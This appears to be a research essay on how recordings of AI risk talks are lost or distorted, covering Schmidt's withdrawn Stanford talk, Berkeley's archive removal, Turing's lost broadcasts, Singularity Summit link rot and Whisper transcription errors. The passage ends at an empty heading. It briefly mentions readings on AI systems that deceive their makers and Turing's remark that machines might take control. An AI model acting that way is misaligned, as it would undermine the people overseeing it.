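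Several copies of the text survive. Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements* is a transcript with a summary at the top. Another transcript, *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I The Age of AI, Eric Schmidt*, is on the code-sharing site GitHub beside a bilingual Chinese version. Its file name appears to be the video's title, with a look-alike character in place of the slash. Downloading programs make that substitution because file names can't contain slashes, so somebody had probably saved the video itself. Stanford may have the original too. According to Grapevine's summary, the university set the video to private, while *Fortune* described it as deleted.

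The GitHub transcript needs to be read with care. In its first line the host says that "today's guest really does need an introduction", when he almost certainly said "doesn't". A moment later he says that Schmidt can stay only "until 5/15". He must have meant 5.15 pm, not 15 May, because the class ran from 4.30 to 5.50 pm.

That slip could easily mislead someone trying to date the talk, and Quartz added to the confusion by placing it in July. The syllabus is the best evidence for the date, because Brynjolfsson last updated it on 15 May, five weeks after the session, and would probably have corrected the entry if Schmidt had come on another day.

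### What the scandal left out

The news coverage is nearly useless to a historian of AI risk looking for Schmidt's views on the dangers of AI in 2024, because it is mostly about office attendance. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned the future of AI briefly in the opening sentence, then moved on to remote work and TikTok. Quartz and Shibu, in *Entrepreneur*, both led with Schmidt's retraction.

The summary on Scraps from the Loft gives a very different impression. It begins with models that can take in much more text at once, AI agents, and systems that turn a written request into action. Schmidt expected these to change society within a few years, perhaps more than social media had. The summary also mentions the growing gap between the leading AI companies and the rest, and the money and energy needed to keep up. These forecasts are about how much AI will change, and a large change need not be dangerous.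 Any claim about how Schmidt saw the dangers should rest on the full transcript, and preferably on a saved copy of the video, because the first line is missing an "n't".

Schmidt's session made the news and 40,000 people watched the recording, but a recording of either of two other sessions on the course could be more useful to a historian. For Schmidt's session, Brynjolfsson assigned articles on great-power competition and national security. He set the optional reading on catastrophic risk and on AI systems that deceive their makers for the following week's session, with Mira Murati of OpenAI. Schmidt had also been on the previous year's schedule, in which Brynjolfsson (2023) listed him for 25 April under "Opportunities and Risks of AI".

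### Berkeley's lecture archive

The University of California, Berkeley, withdrew far more material in 2017, because of disability law rather than any speaker's opinions. The National Association of the Deaf had complained in 2014 that Berkeley's free online lectures lacked captions, and in August 2016 the US Department of Justice found that the university was breaking the law. Berkeley responded by restricting more than 20,000 video and audio files on YouTube and iTunes U, starting on 15 March 2017 (Ravipati, 2017, *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures*). It moved the YouTube videos to a channel that required a campus login.

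The university's other reasons were that the lectures were three to ten years old, many had few viewers, and moving them would protect teachers from "pirates" who reused their work for profit. These reasons may have been genuine, but they also made a forced decision sound routine.

Berkeley announced the removal two weeks in advance, which gave outsiders time to copy the lectures. A site called LBRY did so, according to Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley Deleting Online Content to Comply with Accessibility Orders*. In 2015 the university had said it would alter its recording service to save money, in an announcement that Hack Education (2015) reproduced. The law firm AALRR noted that from that year all new lecture recordings went straight behind the login, so outsiders could not copy them. A historian will therefore have more trouble finding a Berkeley lecture from 2016 than one from 2014, although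 the 2017 removal is better known.

Withdrawing talks for reasons unrelated to their content can still bias a collection that mixes venues. Suppose that 10 of 50 university lectures on AI and 25 of 50 conference talks include warnings of extinction, a true share of 35 per cent. If the university closes its archive, a historian finds only the conference talks and gets 50 per cent. Historians can correct for uneven filming by giving more weight to the venue with fewer recordings, but they can't do so here because no university lectures are left.

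The dispute ended on 2 December 2022, when a court approved a settlement, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Regents of the University of California*. The settlement covers conferences and public lectures as well as courses. Vu (2022), a lawyer who summarized its terms, writes that Berkeley had three years to make its older recordings accessible. On outside hosts such as YouTube, the duty applied only to videos less than two years old or with at least 750 views. An old seminar with 300 views could therefore stay up without captions, while one with 3,000 needed captions or had to come down. Vu thought the Department allowed so much time because the cost might otherwise have led to permanent removals.

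This rule puts popular videos at more legal risk than obscure ones, the reverse of what usually happens. In practice, Berkeley seems to have focused on captions. According to Accessing Higher Ground, a conference on accessibility in education, the university brought its many YouTube channels into one network and tracked their captions to meet the December 2025 deadline. Other large public universities now face a similar choice. They have until 26 April 2027 to meet new federal standards, according to College Help Guide (2026).

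### Turing's lost broadcasts

The BBC did not keep the recordings of Alan Turing's radio talks. It broadcast one of them, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on the Third Programme on 15 May 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage that matters most for a history of AI risk. Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

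There is good evidence that no recording of Turing's 1951 BBC talk survives. Jones (2004) established in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the BBC recorded the talk and four others in the series on acetate discs before transmission, and that none of these recordings is left. Lean (2014) wrote in *Computer Memories of Alan Turing*, a British Library blog post, that there are no known recordings of Turing. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges agrees in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, which also covers a radio discussion Turing joined in January 1952. These writers may have relied on one another, but two other people badly wanted the audio and had to do without it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot hired actors to read from a script, as she recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A contributor to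 the mathematics site The Aperiodical read the 1951 talk aloud himself for *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018).

A disc of Turing speaking could still turn up. The British Library describes a surviving BBC acetate disc, cut at his laboratory in 1951, of three tunes played by the computer. Archivists had trouble working out the correct pitch. A disc of Turing might need its pitch corrected too before anyone could judge how fast or how nervously he spoke.

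There is no sign that anyone singled Turing out. *Pioneers on the air*, an earlier paper by Jones, found transcripts but no sound recordings of the BBC's broadcasts on computers between 1946 and 1956, which numbered 24 by Jones's count.

### What the typescripts preserve

The 1951 talk survives in two forms. One is Turing's own typescript, with handwritten notes, which the Turing Digital Archive lists as *Can digital computers think?* It is evidence of what he planned to say. The other is a transcript that BBC clerks typed from the discs, which is evidence of what listeners heard, apart from some mishearings. Jones silently corrected these when quoting the talks, so anyone who needs the exact wording has to consult the transcript at the BBC's archive in Caversham.

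Nine days after the broadcast, Martin Armstrong reviewed it in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. In the review, which Jones quotes, Armstrong recalled Turing describing people who disliked the idea of thinking machines and asked, "where would we be?" Turing's warning begins with almost the same question, so at least the start of it seems to have gone out on air.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson read from prepared remarks. Proudfoot found that all four had departed from the original script before the broadcast, and that Turing made the most changes. The BBC has the final text. The copies at King's College, Cambridge, which the Turing Digital Archive lists as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, are undated, so historians should compare them with the BBC's text before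 quoting them.

The texts are good enough to compare Turing's forecasts. In May 1951 he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. In January 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance if the questioner could ask anything. He may have become more cautious or had a harder test in mind, and a recording would hardly help to show which.

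A written text can also leave the speaker's tone unclear. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing wrote that machines would not die, would sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would at some stage probably take control. On its blog, Oxford University Press (2018) interprets the remark about wits as mockery of gloomy predictions. Gonçalves thinks Turing was being ironic but did believe that such machines were possible. The words fit either reading. A recorded laugh or pause might have favoured one of them, though people can also joke in a serious tone.

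Accounts of how Turing spoke don't settle it either. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 noted "a definite hesitation in his speech" and advised against using him. The producer of the 1951 talk thought he spoke "quite naturally and unaffectedly". The second opinion is more relevant because it is about the broadcast itself, but the producer may have been biased towards their own programme.

It is unclear how many people heard the "heretical" text. Gonçalves calls it a BBC broadcast, while Turing Digital Archive's *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* lists it as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Both could be right if the BBC broadcast the society's meetings. A talk on the Third Programme typically reached about 90,000 people, while a lecture to a society might reach a few dozen.

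### Sorting the causes

These cases, and others from earlier in the history of AI risk talks, differ in whether the loss depended on what the speaker said.

| Cause | Example | Did the content matter? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker regrets something | Schmidt, 2024 | Yes, but the regretted remark was about Google | Transcripts; perhaps the private original |
| Other people object | Staff pressure over Coleman Hughes's TED talk, 2023 (TED resisted it) | Yes | The posted talk |
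| Somebody posts too early | The TEDx copy of Yudkowsky's talk, 2023 | Apparently not | The official version |
| Law or cost | Berkeley, 2017 | No, but one type of venue lost everything | Originals behind a login; outside copies |
| Nobody keeps the recording | BBC computing talks, 1946–56 | Apparently not | Scripts and transcripts |

Only the first two causes can directly make alarming talks rarer or more common within one venue, and even then the direction is hard to guess. A speaker might withdraw a forecast that came to look foolish, whether it was frightening or reassuring.

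A single withdrawal can also have more than one cause. A university that has to pay for captions may keep the lectures it is proud of and remove an awkward one, and people would then attribute the removal to cost alone.

### Why known cases give no rate

The Schmidt case shows that a speaker can get a university to take down a talk within days, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require knowing how many talks universities posted and how many of those they withdrew. More examples from the news would not help, because reporters tend to cover withdrawn talks by famous people.

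Fame also affects whether a copy survives. Suppose one viewer in 5,000 saves the video. A talk with 40,000 views would then have about eight saved copies on average, and almost certainly at least one. A seminar with 60 views would have about a 1 per cent chance of having any. Publicity about a removal widens this gap, because people who hear about it look for copies and repost them.

Together, the two effects can badly mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100 withdrawn talks, ten are by famous people and 90 by unknown people, and copies of nine talks from each group survive. The press reports the withdrawal of all ten talks by famous people but only two of the others, one of which has a surviving copy. A historian working from press reports would find copies of ten of the 12 talks reported, or 83 per cent, although copies of only 18 per cent of all the withdrawn talks survive.

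Turing's talks illustrate the same bias, since people still look for recordings of his voice because he later became famous. Recordings of the other four speakers in the 1951 series are also lost, and Jones found that historians had paid little attention to their broadcasts. The BBC had, however, typed out what they said. If a graduate student gave an unscripted talk on AI risk in 2012 and quietly deleted the video a year later, there may be no evidence that it existed. To count such cases, a researcher would need a list of posted talks made before any of them disappeared, and would then have to check every address on it.

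## What happens to recordings when hosts change and links fail

The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other future technologies that ran from 2006 to 2012, has such a list. In 2011 somebody posted a *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* on LessWrong, with 127 entries for the first six conferences. The entries include early talks on AI risk by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and talks by Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg from the year they founded DeepMind. The list may well leave out videos that vanished before 2011, but it is a good starting point for tracing what has happened to the files since.

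### From the institute's website to Vimeo and YouTube

The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, ran the Singularity Summit and changed hosts for the recordings several times. By May 2007 it had posted full video and audio of the 2006 talks, according to Boing Boing (2007). It posted the 2007 talks on its own website in July 2008. In *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, a blog post of 13 February, Modha (2009) wrote that the 2008 talks, including his own, were online.

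The 2009 talks went onto a staff member's Vimeo channel. All but a few were up by 10 November, five weeks after the conference, according to The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that had covered the event on its blog. The institute released the 2010 talks in batches on Vimeo and the 2011 talks on both Vimeo and YouTube.

The shrinking delay could mislead anyone who dates talks by when they were uploaded. The 2006 conference would probably appear under 2007 and the 2007 conference under 2008, while the 2008 and 2009 conferences would both appear under 2009. The index would then show 46 talks for 2009 and none for 2006, and the institute's faster posting would look like a surge of interest in the subject.

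Putting a whole conference on one account also makes it more likely that every talk will be lost at once. If the 31 talks in the index for 2009 were on 31 separate accounts, each with a 10 per cent chance of closing, about three talks would be lost on average. If all 31 were on one account with the same chance of closing, the average loss would be the same, but there would be a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole year. Blogs that embed the videos do not keep copies, since an embedded player fetches the file from the original account.

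A second copy on another account helps preserve a talk, even if the quality is poor. *Singularity Summit*, a short LessWrong post, points to unofficial YouTube videos that one commenter thought had come from a mobile phone camera. They are probably from 2011, because another commenter mentions that the physicist Max Tegmark spoke straight after Yudkowsky, and the index lists them together only for that year. The official videos were much better, but the unofficial ones would still be available if the institute's channel closed.

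### Errors in the lists

Readers soon found five faults in the 2011 index, and somebody fixed them all within the same discussion. Three links to talks from that year failed because their addresses contained the code for a line break. Two other 2011 talks, by David Brin and Sharon Bertsch McGrayne, were not listed. Before the fixes, anyone relying on the index could not have reached five of the 24 talks it now has for 2011, or 21 per cent, although the videos themselves were presumably fine. A program that checks links would have counted the three bad addresses as lost videos and could not have detected the two missing talks.

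MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, still available in August 2026, has a later list of 148 entries, 17 of them from 2012. For the earlier years, it includes five entries that the index lacks: two question sessions from 2006, a 2007 talk by Sam Adams, and 2010 talks by Jose Cordeiro and Yudkowsky. It omits a debate between the scientists Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray, which the index includes. For a history of AI risk, the index's most serious omission is Yudkowsky's talk, "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", because someone who used only the index would think that he had just sat on a panel in 2010.

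The lists also name different speakers for a 2007 talk, "Superstition and Forgetfulness". The index credits it to the ethicist Wendell Wallach, while MIRI credits it to Adams and lists Wallach's talk as "The Road to Singularity", a title that also includes "Bioethical Broad Jumps". MIRI is probably right, and the order of its entries suggests how the mistake arose. Most of its 2007 list is alphabetical by title, but Wallach's talk comes directly after "Superintelligence", where "Superstition and Forgetfulness" would belong. Someone seems to have entered Wallach's talk under the wrong title, corrected the title without moving the entry, and added Adams's talk at the end.

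The two lists also share mistakes, which suggests that one came from the other or both from a common source. Both call two different panels from 2007 the "third", and both give a 2008 talk the garbled title "Intel and the continuous of Moore's law". Editors of medieval manuscripts use shared mistakes like these to work out which copies are related. The two lists therefore can't confirm each other, and a talk missing from both may still have taken place. Ned Seeman's 2009 talk about DNA, for example, is on neither list, but The New Atlantis (2009) mentioned it on the day he gave it. Its video may have been among those still missing that November, or the institute may never have posted it.

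### What a move leaves behind

When somebody moves a video to a new host, the picture and sound usually survive, but much of the accompanying information is lost. The new page has a new upload date, and its view count starts from zero. If a talk had 20,000 views on Vimeo and its owner re-uploaded it to YouTube, where it has 400, a historian who sees only the YouTube count will think hardly anyone watched it. The old comments disappear with the old page. The uploader may also write a new description, perhaps years later, when the speaker has become famous or the subject goes by a different name.

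Even the order of the talks can be lost. The older index seems to follow the order in which people spoke, at least for 2007, where it lists the talks by Neil Jacobstein, Ben Goertzel and Paul Saffo just before the panel on which all three sat. In MIRI's mostly alphabetical list, their talks and the panel are scattered. A historian who wanted to know whether one speaker had heard another's argument would do better with the older index, despite its errors.

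Slides are particularly easy to lose because they are often in a separate file. Hassabis spoke in 2010 on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build artificial general intelligence, and his slides were on a separate page from the video. MIRI's list has labels for audio files and transcripts but none for slides, so a reader who started there would not learn that the slide page had existed. If that page fails, the video will still play, and the viewer may notice the loss only when Hassabis refers to a diagram that the camera didn't show clearly.

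MIRI's labels do give a rough picture of which talks have something to fall back on if the video goes.

| Summit | Entries | With audio | With transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 2007 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| 2008 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| 2010 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| 2011 | 24 | 21 | 6 |
| 2012 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Of the 148 entries, 140 are labelled as having audio and only 51 as having a transcript. A label shows that someone once attached a file, but the file may since have disappeared. The eight entries without audio include two that matter for AI risk, Omohundro's 2007 talk on self-improving AI and Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, both of which have transcripts. Three entries have neither audio nor a transcript: Cordeiro's talk, a debate about economic stagnation, and a talk by the quiz champion Ken Jennings.

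A keyword search of the transcripts would cover 2007 and 2012 well and 2008 not at all. The gaps are also linked to content. In 2006, 2009 and 2010, nine entries name Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon or Michael Vassar, all of whom worked for the institute, and eight of the nine have transcripts. Of the other 58 entries, only Hassabis's has one. A historian who searched the text for those years would therefore read almost nothing but the institute's own staff, who were unusually worried about AI.

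Volunteers reported finishing transcripts of at least 11 talks by other speakers, including David Chalmers, but MIRI's list includes none of them. The omission may have been unintentional, since volunteers emailed the transcripts to staff and the texts could have been lost before they reached the website.

### How fast links fail

*Losing My Revolution* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2012) is the best-known early measurement of the general rate of loss. Its links date from 2009 to 2012, so the measurement is now historical. SalahEldeen and Nelson collected links that people had shared about six events, including the death of Michael Jackson, the Egyptian revolution and the uprising in Syria. Many were shortened versions of the same address, so they followed each link to its destination and found 11,051 different pages, images and videos. YouTube was the most common site in four of the six sets.

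They then tried every address repeatedly for a week so that a brief fault would not count as a loss. They also looked for "soft 404s", pages that load normally but no longer contain the linked content. This matters for video because a host may return a page with a notice that the video is unavailable, and a simple link checker would record the link as working.

About 11 per cent of the resources had gone after a year and an average of 27 per cent after two and a half years. SalahEldeen and Nelson summarized the losses with a straight line:

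percentage lost = 0.02 × age in days + 4.20.

The line is only a rough fit. It gives a loss of about 22 per cent at two and a half years, below the observed average, and implies that 4 per cent of links were dead on the day people shared them. It also can't hold for long, because it predicts that about 130 per cent of links from the Summit of October 2009 would be lost by the end of 2026.

A more plausible assumption is that a steady share of the surviving links fails each year. A rate of 12 per cent a year fits both averages and would leave about 11 per cent of the 2009 links working today. This estimate still extrapolates from a few years to seventeen, and from links of every kind to conference videos on one or two accounts. The links can be checked directly, so it would be unwise to assume that nine-tenths of the Summit recordings have vanished.

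When SalahEldeen and Nelson repeated their test a year later, in *Resurrecting My Revolution* (2013), they found that the line's predictions were off by an average of about 4 percentage points. The largest error was for the Egyptian set, where the line predicted that 19.8 per cent would be missing and they found 7.55 per cent. The figure had been 10.48 per cent the year before, so some of the missing material had come back. They estimated that an average of 6.54 per cent of resources had reappeared, and suggested that servers had recovered or that sites had reinstated suspended accounts.

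The Egyptian set also had the most YouTube videos, more than 2,400. SalahEldeen and Nelson did not report losses by site, so it is unclear whether YouTube videos lasted better than other links. Most of this set also came from a website whose users had picked out videos and images they considered important, and people may take more care of such material.

### When the uploader takes the video down

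A failed link doesn't show why a video disappeared. A study of TikTok comes closer to an answer because the site returns codes that hint at the reason. In *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected posts about two German elections and later checked which were still available. The larger set has 743,588 posts from around the federal election of February 2025. When they checked it again in June 2026, sixteen months after the election, 39.7 per cent of the posts were gone. The formula from 2012 would have predicted about 14 per cent.

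Creators had withdrawn about two thirds of the missing posts by deleting them, making them private or closing their accounts. TikTok had removed or restricted the rest. The split is approximate, because TikTok doesn't explain all its codes and posts from accounts that no longer exist count as withdrawn by the creator, even if TikTok banned the creator. The count of missing posts is probably too low, since the researchers collected each day's posts four days later and missed any that had disappeared by then.

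They followed 102,953 posts from an earlier election in the state of Saxony more closely. After one month 6.3 per cent were gone, after three months 17.4 per cent and after four and a half months 20.5 per cent. The share of missing posts that creators had withdrawn themselves rose slightly each time, from 51.5 to 55.9 per cent, because TikTok tended to remove posts early while creators kept withdrawing theirs.

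Posts that mentioned the right-wing party AfD were more likely to disappear than others. They made up 42.6 per cent of the federal set but 49.8 per cent of the posts that disappeared. This implies that about 46 per cent of the posts mentioning the party were lost, compared with 35 per cent of the others, a selection ratio of about 0.82. A researcher counting the remaining posts in June 2026 would have found the party mentioned in about 38 per cent of them. Ruiz and colleagues searched for the name only in written descriptions and hashtags, so they missed posts that mentioned the party only in speech.

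The rate of loss probably doesn't carry over to talks about AI. Most people who post a short video during an election campaign have no reason to keep it online for years, and some have good reason to remove it. A conference organizer usually posts talks as a lasting collection, and a speaker who regrets a remark has to ask someone else to take the video down, as Schmidt did at Stanford. Neither TikTok's figures nor those from 2012 measure lectures separately, so they don't provide a usable rate for talks.

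The finding about who removes videos is more likely to carry over. If most losses come from uploaders, YouTube's stability as a company makes little difference. What happens to the uploaders matters more to a historian, such as a research group closing, an employee leaving with the password to the Vimeo account, or an institute changing its name. The comments under the Summit index alone contain addresses for the Singularity Institute at three web domains. Each change of domain breaks the old links unless somebody sets up redirects and keeps paying for the old name.

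If speakers delete forecasts that have come to look foolish, the kind of forecast most likely to be missing will also depend on when the historian looks.

### Saved pages without the video

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keep dated copies of pages, often have a talk's page but not its video. An archive's crawler, the program that copies pages, saves the files that a page refers to directly. On most video sites, the page contains only a player, which requests the video from a separate server when a viewer presses play. The video arrives in many short pieces, often from addresses that soon expire, and a crawler that doesn't start the player won't request those pieces. Archives have another reason to leave out video files, which are far larger than text.

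A plain audio file is easier to save because it is a single file at a fixed address. The audio versions on MIRI's list may therefore be more likely to survive in an archive than the videos on Vimeo and YouTube.

A saved page is useful even without its video because it can preserve the original title, description, upload date and view count, which a move destroys. TUBE-CENSUS was still able to use such pages in 2026, but the archive favours popular channels, so it is less likely to have the page of a small reading group that filmed its visitors in 2012.

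SalahEldeen and Nelson found that about 41 per cent of the resources they studied were in an archive after two and a half years. They counted a resource as archived if an archive held at least one dated copy from its address. For a YouTube link, that copy could be a page on which the video doesn't play, so the share of videos that people could watch was probably lower.

Archived copies can disappear too. In the study's second test, an average of 7.89 per cent of the resources had fewer copies than the year before, and about 2 per cent had gone from one copy to none. This may be partly because the search service used in the test had stopped counting search engines' temporary copies. A historian who finds a rare talk in an archive should still save it and note the date.

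SalahEldeen and Nelson call a resource "replicated" if it is both online and in an archive, "vulnerable" if it is only online, "endangered" if it is only in an archive, and "unrecoverable" if it is neither. For talks, it is safer to apply these labels to the video itself rather than to its page. If a Summit talk plays on Vimeo but the Wayback Machine has only the page, the talk is vulnerable, although an automatic check would class it as replicated.

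One person could open the links for all 127 Summit entries in a day or two, so there is no need to test only a sample. They should play each recording, check that the speaker matches the entry, and search for another upload before listing it as lost. Failed links are worth retrying a few weeks later, since some may work again.

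## Tests of automatic transcripts and the errors found in AI risk talks

A talk can take an hour to watch, so anyone studying more than a few dozen will want to search their text. Most of the Summit talks on MIRI's list have no transcript. Researchers usually use speech recognition software instead, which makes mistakes ranging from garbled names to whole sentences that nobody spoke.

### How the software chooses words

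Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses an encoder to convert sound into numbers and a decoder to turn those numbers into text. The decoder produces a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each to fit both the sound and the text so far. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, so the decoder also reflects which words people usually say together. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the sound gives little evidence, the decoder relies on these patterns and produces fluent text anyway.

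Favoring likely words helps when a speaker mumbles a common phrase, but it can cause errors with rare names. Suppose a speaker says "Bostrom", and the sound fits that name 20 times better than it fits "Boston". If people say "Boston" 100 times more often in such a sentence, "Boston" is still five times more likely, and it will appear in the transcript. These figures are invented, and Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but the effect is similar. "Bostrom" would become more likely if the speaker had just said "the Oxford philosopher Nick". A term such as "squiggle maximizer" has the same problem, since hardly anyone outside AI safety uses it.

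In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained a version of Whisper to use the audio to put hesitations back into a tidied transcript. With this extra context, its recall of rare words rose from 6.8 to 96.1 per cent. A historian with TED's official subtitles could use such a tool to recover the "ums" and false starts that the subtitlers left out, but not those that TED's video editors had cut from the sound.

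### One wrong word in twenty

Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing the software's text with a careful human transcript, called the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

The error rate counts all errors equally, however much they change the meaning. After Yudkowsky's TED talk, Anderson asked why an AI without envy or anger would want to harm people. In a reader's cleaned-up version of YouTube's transcript, Yudkowsky answers that the harm follows from "almost any of the strange and scrutable things" that AIs might end up wanting. "Scrutable" means understandable, so this version implies that people could understand what such an AI wanted, which is nearly the opposite of his argument. The context calls for "inscrutable", the word he had used a few minutes earlier for the matrices of numbers inside AI systems.

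The sentence has 20 words up to "wanting". If Yudkowsky said "strange and inscrutable things", the transcript has one substitution, an error rate of 5 per cent. A transcript that dropped "of" and "the" instead would have an error rate of 10 per cent but keep the meaning. He may also have said "strange, inscrutable things", because "in" sounds much like an unstressed "and". The reference would then have 19 words, and the transcript would have one substitution and one insertion, or 10.5 per cent.

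It is unclear whether the captions had the wrong word, the reader introduced it while tidying, or Yudkowsky misspoke. Anyone who wants to quote the answer should check the wording against the released video and TED's official transcript.

The same page has two other probable errors. One is "equivalence of biology", where Yudkowsky must have meant "equivalents". The other is in his answer about violence, which says that stopping AI "takes takes state, actors, and international agreements". He almost certainly meant "state actors", or governments, and the comma obscures his point that governments should act and individuals should not. Only the doubled "takes" would count towards the error rate, because researchers commonly remove punctuation before counting errors, as Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023) did in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*.

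### Eight hours of repairs

Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, interviewed Yudkowsky in early 2023 and soon afterwards put listeners' questions to him in a live audio session. A volunteer ran the recording of that session through speech recognition software and spent more than eight hours correcting the transcript before posting it. Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast and used unfamiliar concepts, and the audio had gaps.

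Many errors remained. At one point Yudkowsky praised somebody who was examining the insides of AI systems as if under a microscope, but the transcript had question marks in place of the name. A reader suggested Chris Olah, who is known for that work, but was not sure that the name was audible. A historian would want to know the name because Yudkowsky was pessimistic about nearly all work on AI safety, and this person was an exception.

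Another reader listed about two dozen corrections. One apparently restored the word "exactly" to Yudkowsky's remark, presumably about AI systems, that you can't calculate exactly how large is too large. Without that word, he seems to deny that anyone could estimate the limit. The same reader suspected that "pure escape" was really "purest cap", with "cap" being the start of a longer word. That error would be hard to notice because people would expect Yudkowsky to discuss an AI escaping human control.

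A second volunteer called the text "extremely error-laden" and doubted that it was much use to anyone but a very careful reader. He then posted corrected transcripts of both conversations, leaving out the first 15 minutes of the question session as promotional material. The cut makes the text easier to read, but it removed an offer of a limited-edition digital collectible, which is some evidence of the audience Yudkowsky was addressing.

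These repairs were possible because several people cared about the interview and knew the subject well enough to recognize a missing name. A 2009 talk by a little-known speaker is unlikely to get the same attention.

### Error rates for lectures and talks

In the largest test on material resembling AI talks, Rai and colleagues compared human transcripts of 9,860 recorded lectures with YouTube's captions and with text from a small version of Whisper. The lectures, by 332 speakers, came from NPTEL, an Indian programme of free online university courses. Whisper's median error rate was 11.8 per cent, or roughly 740 errors in a typical lecture of about 6,300 words. The most common error for both programs was substituting one word for another. Since the study dates from 2023, its rates are now a better guide to old transcripts than to new ones.

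Computer science was one of the two engineering subjects with the highest error rates in both programs. The slowest third of lectures also had a higher error rate than the fastest third, with a median of 15.3 per cent against 13.9 for YouTube, mainly because the software inserted more words. Lecturers who had started teaching by 1980 had the highest error rates of any age group. Rai and colleagues found that these lecturers often filled gaps with "uh" and "ok" and wrote on noisy blackboards. Some of the errors may be harmless omissions of these fillers, which the human transcripts included.

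Such differences could bias a search for AI risk arguments. If older computer scientists were more sceptical of the danger than younger philosophers, and software got more of the computer scientists' words wrong, a keyword search would underrepresent the sceptics unless the historian corrected each group's count separately.

Whisper is no longer the most accurate program. Zolkepli cites an average error rate of 8.1 per cent for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 on 25 mostly European languages, against 9.9 per cent for Whisper's large-v3 model. But people download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from the main public site for such models, compared with 55,000 for Canary. Historians will therefore probably keep coming across Whisper transcripts.

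Its error rate depends heavily on the speech.

| Speech | Software | Word error rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | Whisper large-v3 | 3.5% | Zolkepli |
| TED talks | Whisper | 5.7% or 7.3% | Wagner and colleagues |
| Indian engineering lectures | Whisper, small English model | 12.2% | Rai and colleagues |
| The same lectures | YouTube captions | 14.8% | Rai and colleagues |
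| Everyday Malaysian speech | Whisper large-v3 | 31.8% | Zolkepli |

TED talks have two error rates because Wagner and colleagues scored the same Whisper output against two human transcripts, one with every hesitation and one without. By either measure, Whisper lost 3.8 per cent of the words that were part of the speaker's message, or about 95 words in a talk of 2,500. Most would be unimportant, but "not" or "unlikely" could be among them.

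The error rate for a conference talk on AI risk probably falls between those for the audiobooks and the Malaysian recordings, in which people often switch languages within a sentence. Recordings range from TED talks, with a rehearsed speaker and a good microphone, to questions from the back of a university seminar room, which may have neither. The researchers do not report separate error rates for rare names, so a historian has to measure those for each collection. One way is to listen to a sample of talks, note each time someone says "Omohundro" or "Yudkowsky", and count how many of these the transcripts get right.

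### Text that nobody spoke

Garbled words at least mark places where somebody spoke, but speech recognition software can also produce hallucinations, fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for the study of a language disorder. According to Zolkepli, about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38 per cent, or about 50 clips, were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Hallucinations were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

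Those figures are old, but many existing transcripts date from the same period. The 1 per cent rate applies to clips, not whole talks. If every half-minute of a 40-minute talk carried that risk independently, the transcript would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one invented passage. The real chance may well be lower for a fluent speaker who rarely pauses.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, noise and silence, after removing every file labelled as containing voices or music. The model produced words for 40.3 per cent of the recordings. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited subtitles to a volunteer organization. These phrases are common in the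 online video transcripts on which OpenAI trained the model.

Talks contain many stretches without speech, such as applause, laughter and the silence while a laptop restarts. To test how these affect transcription, Barański and colleagues took 80 short clips that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and added other sounds before or after the words. They detected hallucinations in 0.3 per cent of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9 per cent with ten seconds and 44.5 per cent with thirty. Whisper processes audio in segments of up to 30 seconds, and the hallucination rate rose noticeably once a file exceeded that length.

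A standing ovation could therefore easily add words to a transcript. Most would be polite phrases that don't affect a study of the speaker's argument, though they might make it hard to tell whether the speaker thanked the audience. The Whisper transcript of Yudkowsky's TED talk ends with a thank-you just where the applause begins. He almost certainly said it, because the separate transcript made from YouTube's captions opens with the same sentence.

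Repetition is more likely to mislead readers. When sounds were added to the audio, most of Whisper's resulting hallucinations repeated earlier text. If a transcript shows a speaker saying "we all die" three times before a burst of applause, a reader could mistake a transcription error for rhetoric.

### Fixes and their side effects

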